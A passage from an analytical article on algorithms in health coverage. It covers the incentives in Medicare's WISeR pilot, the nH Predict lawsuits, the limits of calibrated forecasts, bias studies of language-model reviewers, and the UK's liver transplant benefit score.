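Because the benchmark is an average, the company earns the same amount whether Ray's operation would have cost \$6,000 or \$14,000. The formula also leaves out the cost of the care he receives instead. If he spends the next three months on painkillers and physiotherapy, or goes to hospital because he can't stand, Medicare will save less than the benchmark implies, but the company's payment will not change. When the company reviews a bill after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount billed at Medicare's rates, and the other steps are the same.

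Other accounts put the companies' share at 10–20% of savings. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*, for example, puts it at up to 20%. Those accounts most likely describe earlier terms, because CMS revised its guide in December 2025 to reflect a change in the payment method. The current formula can also produce similar figures after deductions. In Ray's case, the company receives 22.5% of the benchmark at full quality and 20.25% at the lowest score.

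### How the chance of reversal changes the incentive

CMS does not pay for a denial if the company approves a resubmission the doctor sent within 120 days, or if Medicare pays after an appeal. If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the company, CMS takes the money back. If $p$ is the probability of such an approval or a successful appeal, the company's expected payment for a denial is $(1-p)V$.

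| Chance of reversal | Expected payment at the top quality score | Expected payment at the lowest quality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | \$2,250 | \$2,025 |
| 20% | \$1,800 | \$1,620 |
| 50% | \$1,125 | \$1,013 |
| 80% | \$450 | \$405 |
| 100% | \$0 | \$0 |

This rule discourages companies from issuing obviously wrong denials, but only if doctors contest them. Suppose Ray clearly meets the criteria, so a challenge would succeed 90% of the time. If his surgeon always contests denials, the chance of reversal is 90%, and the company's expected payment is \$225. If the surgeon contests only three denials in ten, the chance falls to 27% and the expected payment rises to about \$1,640. Ray's medical need is the same in both cases, but the expected payment differs because of how much time his surgeon's office has for paperwork.

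The 120-day limit weakens the rule further. Suppose the company denies Ray's request on March 1, and the surgeon resubmits it on July 10 after collecting new scans. Under the guide's definitions, CMS treats the July submission as a new request, so an approval would not cancel the payment for the March denial. A second denial could apparently earn the company a second payment for the same operation.

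The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent by itself. A company with 1,000 denials like Ray's that stood would earn \$2.25 million with the top score and \$2.025 million with the lowest. With the lowest score, it could make up the difference with only 112 more such denials.

WISeR's payment formula therefore has a proxy gap. The government wants to avoid paying for unnecessary care, but it counts denials that stand, including wrongful ones that nobody contested. The formula would reward a company that tuned its software to flag expensive requests from doctors who rarely resubmit. There is no public evidence that any company has done this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot, says little is known about how the companies' AI systems work.

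### The government's case

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which CMS argues often leads to unnecessary treatment. For example, a clinic that bills for every application of a skin substitute earns more by applying more, whether or not the wound is healing. If nobody checks, Medicare and patients share the bill for unnecessary treatment, and patients also bear its risks. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS also cited an estimate that about 25% of US health care spending is wasteful. That estimate covers the whole health system, so it does not show how much of the spending on these particular services is waste.

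Paying reviewers a share of the savings also gives them a reason to invest in better ways of detecting waste. Medicare's regional contractors are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, which gives them no reason to deny necessary care but also little reason to look hard for waste. CMS points to private Medicare Advantage plans as evidence that AI and similar tools can reduce waste, though those plans also reverse many of their denials when patients appeal.

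The agency built several protections into the pilot. The companies must apply Medicare's existing criteria, and they receive nothing for denials that doctors or patients overturn within the rules. The pilot excludes emergency department services. A company that denies a request must suggest clinically appropriate alternatives. The exemptions spare doctors with high approval rates most of the paperwork, and CMS can demand a corrective action plan from a company that performs badly.

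Together, these protections hold WISeR's reviewers to a stricter standard than a simple payment per denial would. But most of them depend on someone noticing an error. The doctor has to resubmit, someone has to risk an unpaid bill before appealing, and CMS has to audit the decisions.

### What the released records show

In September 2026, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records from its lawsuit, including contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors. Two companies had together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, a WISeR company that reviews requests in Washington, had denied more than it approved.

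Those numbers do not show how many denials were wrongful. Some requests probably failed because doctors were new to the process and left out documents, and others may have been for treatment the patient did not need. Independent clinicians would have to review a sample of the files to tell these cases from wrongful denials. In a March 17 letter quoted by Hanson, CMS complained that some of Virtix's decision letters were blank or unfinished, and that its "denial patterns" cast doubt on whether it was complying with the pilot's rules.

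The evidence of delay is much clearer. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced 800 more pages of records on October 27. Hanson describes the letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. On February 6, Genzeon, the New Jersey company, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, missed its January 5 deadline for opening its online portal, and then an extended deadline of February 5.

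Genzeon accepted responsibility and told CMS that it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said that its clinical reviews were unaffected.

In a March survey about Innovaccer, one doctor reported that three patients awaiting approval for the same kind of operation as Ray's had cried in severe pain. Another doctor had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that each request needs, and had cancelled operations in the meantime. In April, 16 Washington hospitals told their state association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints from doctors and patients.

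These accounts are credible evidence that people suffered while they waited. But they come from doctors and hospitals that chose to respond, so they cannot show how common such harm was. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

### Separating faults from the incentive

The payment formula does not explain most of the delays. A company earns nothing while a request is pending, and late answers lower its quality score. The clearest evidence comes from Innovaccer, which warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. According to EFF, the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. A company trying to maximise its payments would not choose to approve everything, yet doctors in Ohio still reported long waits. Those waits look like ordinary staffing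 and software failures, which competent operation could have prevented without changing the formula.

CMS has treated them as failures of this kind. In February, it demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), it later also took corrective action against Virtix, over missed deadlines rather than the accuracy of its AI.

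Some faults can nevertheless increase a company's income, even if no one there intends it. A surgeon who receives a blank denial letter doesn't know which document to add, so the denial is more likely to stand. A slow answer to a resubmission can have the same effect, because he may give up.

In a denial caused by the incentive, by contrast, the software would work and the letter would arrive on time, but the company would decide a doubtful case against the patient because approval pays nothing. Virtix's high denial rate is consistent with this, but also with poor paperwork from doctors or a strict reading of the criteria. All six companies work under the same formula, and at least one planned to approve everything, so the formula alone cannot explain the differences between them. A fair test would pay some reviewers a flat fee and others by WISeR's formula, assign similar requests to both,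 and have independent clinicians check the decisions.

### Fewer treatments in the pilot states

The newest data on treatment come from a study that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in JAMA in October 2026. They used a large database of electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after. Steroid injections for back pain fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

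The researchers also examined services that CMS planned to include in WISeR but never did. Use of these services did not change significantly, which suggests that prior authorisation caused most of the drop in the services that were included. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the unadjusted figures.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
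| --- | --- | --- |
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% |

The last row still shows a gap of seven percentage points, which is small enough to be chance but could also mean that some of the decline had another cause. The university says the study compared traditional Medicare patients, but Levin-Scherz says the data include other patients too. If he is right, the drop among traditional Medicare patients may have been larger than the study suggests, because WISeR does not apply to the others.

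The effect on injections fell from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned how to document their requests, or the companies may have fixed their systems. Either explanation would mean that some patients who missed treatment in the first quarter met the criteria all along. Some patients may also have had their injections a few months late.

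In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also does not isolate the effect of the payment formula, because it compares states with and without WISeR, and any form of prior authorisation might have reduced treatment.

### Whether prior authorisation saves more than it costs

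The strongest evidence that prior authorisation can save money comes from Medicare's drug benefit. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied people with low incomes whom Medicare had assigned at random to private drug plans. Some plans required prior authorisation for a given drug and others covered it without that requirement. The random assignment let the researchers compare similar patients in different plans. These patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs, so price differences could not explain the results.

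Prior authorisation reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. About half the patients it deterred took a related drug instead, and the rest took neither. The restrictions in force from 2007 to 2015 saved about \$96 per person per year in drug spending and cost about \$10 in paperwork. The savings estimate comes from a model of how patients would have behaved without the restrictions, and the paperwork estimate relies on earlier studies of the cost per request.

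Whether patients were better off overall is less clear. The researchers estimated how much people would have been willing to pay for the drugs they gave up. The loss was about \$56 per person per year if the restrictions deterred only those who valued the drugs least, and about \$207 if they deterred people at random. Subtracting the loss and the paperwork costs from the \$96 gives a net gain of about \$30 in the first case and a net loss of about \$121 in the second. The estimated health effects were too imprecise to show which case is right, and are compatible with either serious harm or real benefit.

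Two details of the study bear on WISeR. The savings depended on insurers targeting the right drugs, mostly expensive ones with few users. In a simulation that extended prior authorisation to every drug, the added paperwork cost more than it saved. Brot and colleagues also suggest that prior authorisation works best when it produces useful information about the patient, and cite research on physical therapy in which the benefit came mainly from monitoring rather than from the burden. On that view, a long wait or a blank letter adds to the burden without giving the reviewer any useful information.

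Medicare's trial of prior authorisation for ambulance trips had good results on average, but a small group of patients apparently had trouble getting to treatment. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* found that total spending fell and most measures of quality and access did not change. However, scheduled dialysis fell by 1% and unscheduled dialysis rose by about 19%. The study found no increase in hospital stays, but emergency dialysis is stressful and can be dangerous if it happens repeatedly.

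For some treatments, prior authorisation probably costs money. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* examined a drug for opioid addiction in Medicare plans. When plans stopped requiring approval, hospital admissions fell by about 24%, and other health spending fell by roughly ten times as much as drug spending rose. Plans did not drop the requirement at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Under a payment formula like WISeR's, each denial of the drug would still have counted as a saving.

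WISeR's current list avoids most treatments of this kind because CMS selected services with doubtful value and excluded emergency care. But the list could change, since EFF found a June 2025 planning document that considers adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport. Delays and wrongful denials would do much more damage for these services than for steroid injections.

### Action in Congress

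Opponents in Congress have tried to end the pilot in two ways. The first was a resolution to repeal it under the Congressional Review Act. This became possible on May 12, 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) explains that such a resolution can avoid a Senate filibuster if it meets certain conditions. Democrats introduced one on May 20, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking it up.

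The second attempt came in June, when the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. According to Hanson, that law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to attach the ban to a spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027.

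## Applying a group's average to one patient

Joan Pruitt's insurer chose day 17 because past patients like her had stayed for 17 days on average. Real insurers have obtained such forecasts from nH Predict, a tool developed by naviHealth, which manages rehabilitation and nursing stays for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020, and Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, has been a customer. Patients have sued both, alleging that the insurers used the tool to override their doctors.

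### What nH Predict estimates

The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, it matches patients on diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool considers a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities, and is not generative AI (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

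Length of stay is only one of the tool's outputs. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) also lists the function a patient may regain, the intensity of therapy, the risk of returning to hospital, the help needed after discharge, and where similar patients went next. Such forecasts can help families prepare. If Pruitt's family learns in the first week that she will probably come home in about 17 days, they have time to fit a handrail by the front steps.

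The memorandum describes a process in which people make every decision. About 1,500 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients already in nursing facilities. The coordinators can extend coverage but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay still qualifies, one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

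UnitedHealth says the coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review, and that the medical directors do not rely on it when they refuse care. It also says coordinators have not used the tool for any part of their reviews of admission requests since May 2023. That wording suggests that some did before then.

### The 1% target

The main evidence against this account comes from the health news outlet STAT, which spoke to naviHealth employees. *Denied by AI*, an Online Journalism Awards entry describing STAT's investigation, says the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees were under pressure to follow the projections almost exactly or face dismissal. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually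 Stands* that the target dates from 2023 and appears in naviHealth's internal documents.

The target therefore has better support than most of the claims about nH Predict. The complaints also allege that managers disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecast, whatever the patient needed. UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. Humana gave a broader denial in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), calling the allegations "categorically false" and saying that its doctors make each decision individually, using only Medicare's coverage criteria.

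UnitedHealth refused a larger share of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) after naviHealth began managing that care in July 2019. According to Healthcare Dive's coverage of *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the refusal rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rate for skilled nursing facilities increased ninefold.

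These figures cover requests for admission, so they do not show how often the insurer cut a stay short. They also don't separate the algorithm's effect from that of naviHealth's other changes. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* quotes an April 2022 instruction to naviHealth's customer service staff not to help providers answer questions on prior authorisation requests. That instruction could have raised refusals without any forecast. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealth, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that documents it had obtained indicated insurers were looking for ways to deny more of this expensive care.

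The most widely repeated allegation, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", is also the weakest. As Potter explains, the figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. It doesn't directly measure the accuracy of a model that outputs a number of days, and patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but it cites a study of insurance sold under the Affordable Care Act in 2021, which is a different market. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage is far higher, at 11.5% of refused requests.

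### The Lokken and Barrows lawsuits

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the case against UnitedHealth that began in Minnesota in November 2023.

JoAnne Barrows was 86 when she broke her leg in November 2021. Her doctors put the leg in a cast and told her to keep weight off it for six weeks. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana says that the insurer ended her cover after about two weeks in a rehabilitation facility, when she was bedridden, using a catheter, and had to keep weight off the leg for four more weeks. Her family appealed and lost, paid for some care themselves, and then took her home, where she could not reach the toilet without help. Her estate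 now leads the case in Kentucky.

An average can miss facts about one person, such as Barrows's six-week restriction. But the restriction does not prove that Humana owed her the extra weeks. An insurer could argue that a woman waiting for a bone to heal mainly needed help with washing, dressing and moving, rather than daily skilled care. Her doctor, however, recommended more rehabilitation. Someone would have to examine her records to settle the question, and the complaint alleges that Humana relied on the model instead.

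In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the Minnesota case because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court will ask whether the company kept that promise, and will probably not decide whether any patient needed more care.

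UnitedHealth then tried to limit the early exchange of evidence to the named patients. The court refused in September 2025, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, which could show how managers applied the 1% target. The company may withhold the tool's source code, data and underlying medical guidelines. The case could therefore reveal much about management without producing an independent test of the forecasts.

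By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about money. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) says members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they had paid for. On that theory, a patient could recover money even if the refusal was medically correct. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a company has filed with a regulator.

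In the Kentucky case, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The courts in both cases must next decide whether the patients can sue as a class, on behalf of everyone in the same position. Humana argues that the proposed class probably includes millions of people whose cases its doctors decided individually.

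The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026 to request class status and Humana until January 13, 2027 to respond. In the Minnesota case, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets the deadline for the request at December 31, 2026. Written arguments in both cases continue into April 2027 or later, so rulings on class status are unlikely before spring 2027. The Minnesota case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

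### A forecast with no average error

Even if their doctors make every decision, as UnitedHealth and Humana say, it matters how closely those decisions follow the forecast, because even a calibrated forecast can be a bad rule for ending care.

If a hundred patients with Pruitt's profile need 17 days on average, and their needs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 days, about two-thirds of them need between 12 and 22 days. The model forecasts 17 days for each of them, so its average error is zero.

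The insurer ends cover on day 17 for everyone still in the facility, and patients who recover sooner leave when they are ready. About 50 patients then lose cover too early. Writing $Y$ for the days a patient needs and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, their average shortfall is

$$E[Y - 17 \mid Y > 17] = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 5 \times 0.8 = 4 \text{ days}.$$

Fifty patients who are each 4 days short lose about 200 days in total, so the insurer covers about 1,500 of the 1,700 days the group needs. Patients who recover early don't reduce this shortfall, because someone who is ready on day 12 can't pass her five unused days to someone who needs 22.

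The losses are also uneven. About 34 patients are short by less than five days, 14 by five to ten days, and two by more than ten. Pruitt, who needs 26 days, is nine days short.

The target STAT reported, keeping the average stay within 1% of the forecast, differs somewhat from a strict cutoff of this kind. Staff who followed the cutoff would miss that target, because the average stay would fall to 15 days, 12% below the forecast. The effect of such a target depends on how many patients it covers. If ten thousand patients all stayed exactly as long as they needed, their average stay would almost always fall within 1% of an accurate forecast, and nobody would have to shorten a stay. A coordinator with a hundred such patients would meet the target only about 27% of the time, and would otherwise have to change how long people stayed to meet it.

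If managers applied the target to each patient, a 17-day forecast would have a margin of about four hours. The phrase "overall target" suggests an average across many patients, but the employees' accounts of pressure suggest the target affected individual stays. The evaluation records in the Minnesota case may show which reading is right.

### The reference class problem

The forecast of 17 days depends on which patients the developers counted as similar to Pruitt. She is a woman of 79 with a broken hip, and she had a stroke years ago. Suppose she also had surgery within a day of her fall. Each of these facts places her in a different group with a different average. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such groups the reference class problem.

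Suppose the hundred patients divide as follows.

| How the developers group patients | Pruitt's group | Forecast for Pruitt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All together | All 100 patients | 17 days |
| By time to surgery | 60 who had surgery within a day | 15 days |
| By past stroke | 20 who had a stroke | 25 days |
| By both | 8 who had a stroke and early surgery | 22 days |

All four forecasts are calibrated, and so would be the forecasts from any other grouping, because a model that gives each person their group's true average is right on average for everyone who gets the same number. An insurer could therefore choose the grouping that gives Pruitt 15 days and truthfully report that its model is calibrated.

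Other tests can narrow the choice. Grouping patients by past stroke reduces the typical error from 5 days to 3, while grouping them by time to surgery reduces it only to about 4.4. Multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration, requires forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups. The 15-day forecast would fail that test, because patients with a past stroke need far more days than a model based on surgery times predicts.

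But the developers can test only the groups that appear in their data. They could narrow Pruitt's group further by adding her weak left leg and the four steps to her front door. Each detail would make the group's average fit her better but also less reliable, because it would be based on fewer past stays. Soon the group would contain only Pruitt, and there would be no past stays to average.

In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid examines whether a person has a true individual risk. He contrasts two approaches. One starts with frequencies in a group and applies them to a member, which raises the question of which group to use. The other starts with a probability for each person and checks those probabilities against what happens across many people.

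Under the second approach, Pruitt's risk still depends on what the forecaster knows, even though the approach seems to avoid choosing a group. In Dawid's analysis, two forecasters who have the same information and pass a sufficiently demanding set of calibration tests must give nearly the same probabilities in the long run. But if only one of them knows about strokes, both can pass the tests available to them and still disagree about Pruitt. Dawid ends without a complete definition of individual risk and calls the concept "subtle and elusive".

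The insurer cannot defend the number 17 as a fact about Pruitt, because it is a fact about a group that somebody chose. This does not make every forecast arbitrary. The model that includes strokes is better than the one that leaves them out, and a doctor also judges patients partly by experience with similar ones.

### What better prediction would change

If developers improve the model by adding past strokes, and the standard deviation of its errors falls from 5 days to 3, patients who lose cover early will be 2.4 days short on average instead of 4. About 50 patients will still lose cover early. As long as the errors are symmetrical and the insurer stops paying on the forecast day, about half of the patients will need longer than their forecast, however small the errors become.

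Juan Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) compares better prediction with other ways a programme can improve people's lives, such as serving more people. Perdomo uses several standard statistical models to work out when a small improvement in prediction does more good than a small expansion of access. A planner can then weigh the benefit of each against its cost.

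The following version of that comparison, for nursing stays, assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that patients leave as soon as they are ready.

| Rule | Patients who lose cover early | Average shortfall | Needed days not covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at the forecast (standard deviation 5 days) | 50 | 4.0 days | 200 |
| Stop at a better forecast (standard deviation 3 days) | 50 | 2.4 days | 120 |
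| Stop two days after the original forecast | 34 | 3.3 days | 115 |

By changing one number in its rule, the insurer could allow everyone two more days if they need them. This helps patients as a whole slightly more than the better model does, and it reduces the number who lose cover early. The insurer pays for about the same number of additional days either way. The better model still helps some patients more, particularly those like Pruitt whose forecast rises from 17 days to 25.

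A third option is to decide when to end care by checking the patient instead of using the forecast. If a clinician reviewed everyone still in the facility on day 17, and every three days after that, a hundred patients would need about 93 reviews. The reviews would also catch people who stayed after they had recovered, which concerns insurers because a facility may earn more from a longer stay. The clinician wouldn't have to predict how long Pruitt needs, because they could watch her try to climb four steps.

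UnitedHealth says its model's forecast only helps to set review dates. If that is accurate, the model's errors mostly affect when a reviewer looks at the file. But the same errors would determine who got care if managers also expected the review to confirm the forecast.

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024), Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt compare two ways to allocate help among people who belong to larger units, such as hospitals, schools or neighbourhoods. A planner can pay for predictions about each person and help those at highest risk, or use averages to find the worst-off units and help people there. In their model, individual prediction does better only when the units are fairly similar and the budget is large.

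Suppose ten nursing facilities have 100 patients each, and 150 of the 1,000 patients are likely to decline without extra physiotherapy. An insurer can pay to treat 100 patients. If 60 of the 150 are in one badly run facility, treating everyone there reaches all 60. A model that selects 100 patients individually and is right about half of them reaches only 50, and the insurer also has to pay for the model. If the 150 are spread evenly across the facilities, treating everyone in one facility reaches only 15, and the model is much better.

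Both papers evaluate an allocation by its total benefit, so they apply best to extra help that nobody is entitled to. They apply less well to nursing stays, because Medicare's criteria entitle some patients to them. According to Becker's, Medicare's 2024 guidance lets plans use algorithms to help predict patients' needs but does not let plans base coverage decisions on algorithms alone.

### Language models as reviewers

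A language model might also reduce the problem, because it can read the notes that a fixed set of inputs leaves out. nH Predict matches patients on a limited list of characteristics. A language model could read the physiotherapist's comment about Pruitt's left leg and compare it with the coverage rules. It could also assess whether she needs daily skilled care today, rather than forecast her total stay as nH Predict does.

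Published tests give some reasons for caution. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real. They varied the description of each patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation but kept the clinical details the same. The models' advice changed with the description. For example, they recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes, and mental health assessments for some groups far more often than doctors thought necessary.

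This is the reference class problem in a less visible form. Nobody told the models to group patients by income, but their advice still depended on income. A court can ask for the list of nH Predict's inputs, but a language model's input is the whole record, so researchers have to change one detail at a time to find out which ones affect the advice.

Writing style can also affect a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language to patients' messages. Across four models, these changes made advice to manage the problem at home about 7–9% more common. A hurriedly typed nursing note could plausibly have a similar effect on a coverage decision, though the study did not test this.

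Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a consumer product in *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations* (2026). Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the circumstances to obtain 960 responses. The system recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

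None of these three studies tested a model on applying Medicare's rules to a complete nursing record, and newer models may do better. The studies are more useful as a guide to testing. Before relying on a model to review stays, an insurer could change irrelevant details in real records and check that the model's answers stay the same. It could also have independent clinicians review the same cases without seeing those answers.

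The choice of what to predict matters here too. In 2025 Mike Gartner released the *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, which includes a benchmark for predicting the outcomes of insurance appeals, to help patients and regulators. Insurers have an interest in similar predictions. Fierce Healthcare reports that by December 2022 UnitedHealth had a working group on using machine learning to predict which post-acute cases patients were most likely to appeal and win. An insurer could use such a model to find its mistakes and approve those requests at once, or to identify the wrong refusals that nobody was likely to challenge. There is no public evidence that UnitedHealth did the latter.

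A model that reads the whole file still depends on what people wrote in it. If the physiotherapist never recorded the four steps at Pruitt's front door, neither a language model nor a doctor reading the same notes can take them into account unless someone phones the facility to ask.

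## Maximising life-years in liver allocation

In the American examples, insurers and reviewers keep or earn money when they refuse care. Nobody profits in this way under the United Kingdom's National Liver Offering Scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, runs the scheme, and UK transplant centres do not compete financially, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. A liver that one patient does not receive is meant to go to another. Yet the scheme's formula has given low priority to many younger adults and, in its first years, to people with liver cancer.

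The UK's national liver offering scheme began in March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose the recipient by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the scheme's aims as more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 781 people were on the list on 31 March 2025.

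### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The designers chose between versions of the three principles that Das describes. In a guide for patients, the charity British Liver Trust calls them need (the sickest first), utility (the longest life after a transplant) and benefit (the most time gained). NHS Blood and Transplant asked a working group for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. In November 2014 the group recommended a system based on benefit.

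Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a liver from an adult donor who has died by brain-stem criteria is offered first to people with the most urgent claims, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed. If none of them takes it, a computer randomly selects one of two lists. The main list, selected with 90% probability, is for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the liver cancer that the scheme covers. The other, selected with 10% probability, is for people with less common reasons for a transplant, called variant syndromes, and is ranked by waiting time.

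On the main list, the computer removes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It then calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each remaining patient, using 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, blood test results and, for people with cancer, the number and size of tumours. The patient with the highest score within the blood-group rules gets the offer. The transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer, and if it declines, the offer goes to the next patient.

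The score is the patient's predicted survival with this liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant, counting only the next five years. If $S_T(t)$ is the chance of being alive $t$ years after a transplant, and $S_W(t)$ the chance of being alive after $t$ years without one, then

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_T(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_W(t)\,dt.$$

Each integral is the average number of years, out of the next five, that patients like this one would live. Guides for patients often simplify this to a difference in the chance of surviving five years.

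The score governs only some transplants. About half of donor livers come from people who died after their hearts stopped. These livers go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient, so a patient with a low score may still receive one.

### What a five-year window leaves out

Nadia, aged 30, and Graham, aged 60, are invented patients. Without a transplant, Nadia's death rate is 0.10 per year and Graham's is 0.25. After a transplant, each has a death rate of 0.035 per year for the first ten years, so about 84% of such patients survive for five years. At a constant death rate $r$, a patient can expect to live $(1-e^{-5r})/r$ of the next five years.

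| | Nadia, 30 | Graham, 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Five-year score | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Remaining life with a transplant | 30 years | 15 years |
| Remaining life without one | 10 years | 4 years |
| Lifetime gain | 20 years | 11 years |

Graham gets the liver, although Nadia would gain nearly twice as many years from it. The score counts about 16% of his lifetime gain and 3% of hers. Most of her benefit comes after the fifth year, because she would probably survive until then without a transplant.

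Graham would still come first over a ten-year window, with a score of 4.8 to Nadia's 2.1. To solve the problem, the window has to be long enough to include the decades in which a young recipient is alive and an older one is not.

The UK score covers a five-year window, so it can record a gain of at most five years for anyone, but even the average gain can be larger. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had transplants with people who did not, at four levels of disease severity. The average difference in life expectancy ranged from 5.4 to 6.6 years.

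American lung allocation once used an even shorter time horizon. Its score took the days a patient could expect to live in the year after a transplant and subtracted twice the days they could expect to live in a year without one. *Efficiency in Lung Transplant Allocation Strategies* (2018) reports that critics said this ignored long-term benefit, and that five-year survival fell slightly after the score was introduced. A score that gives such weight to urgency also selects sicker patients, so the fall doesn't prove the critics right. Cleveland Clinic reports that the United States introduced a new lung allocation system in early 2023.

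### Younger patients

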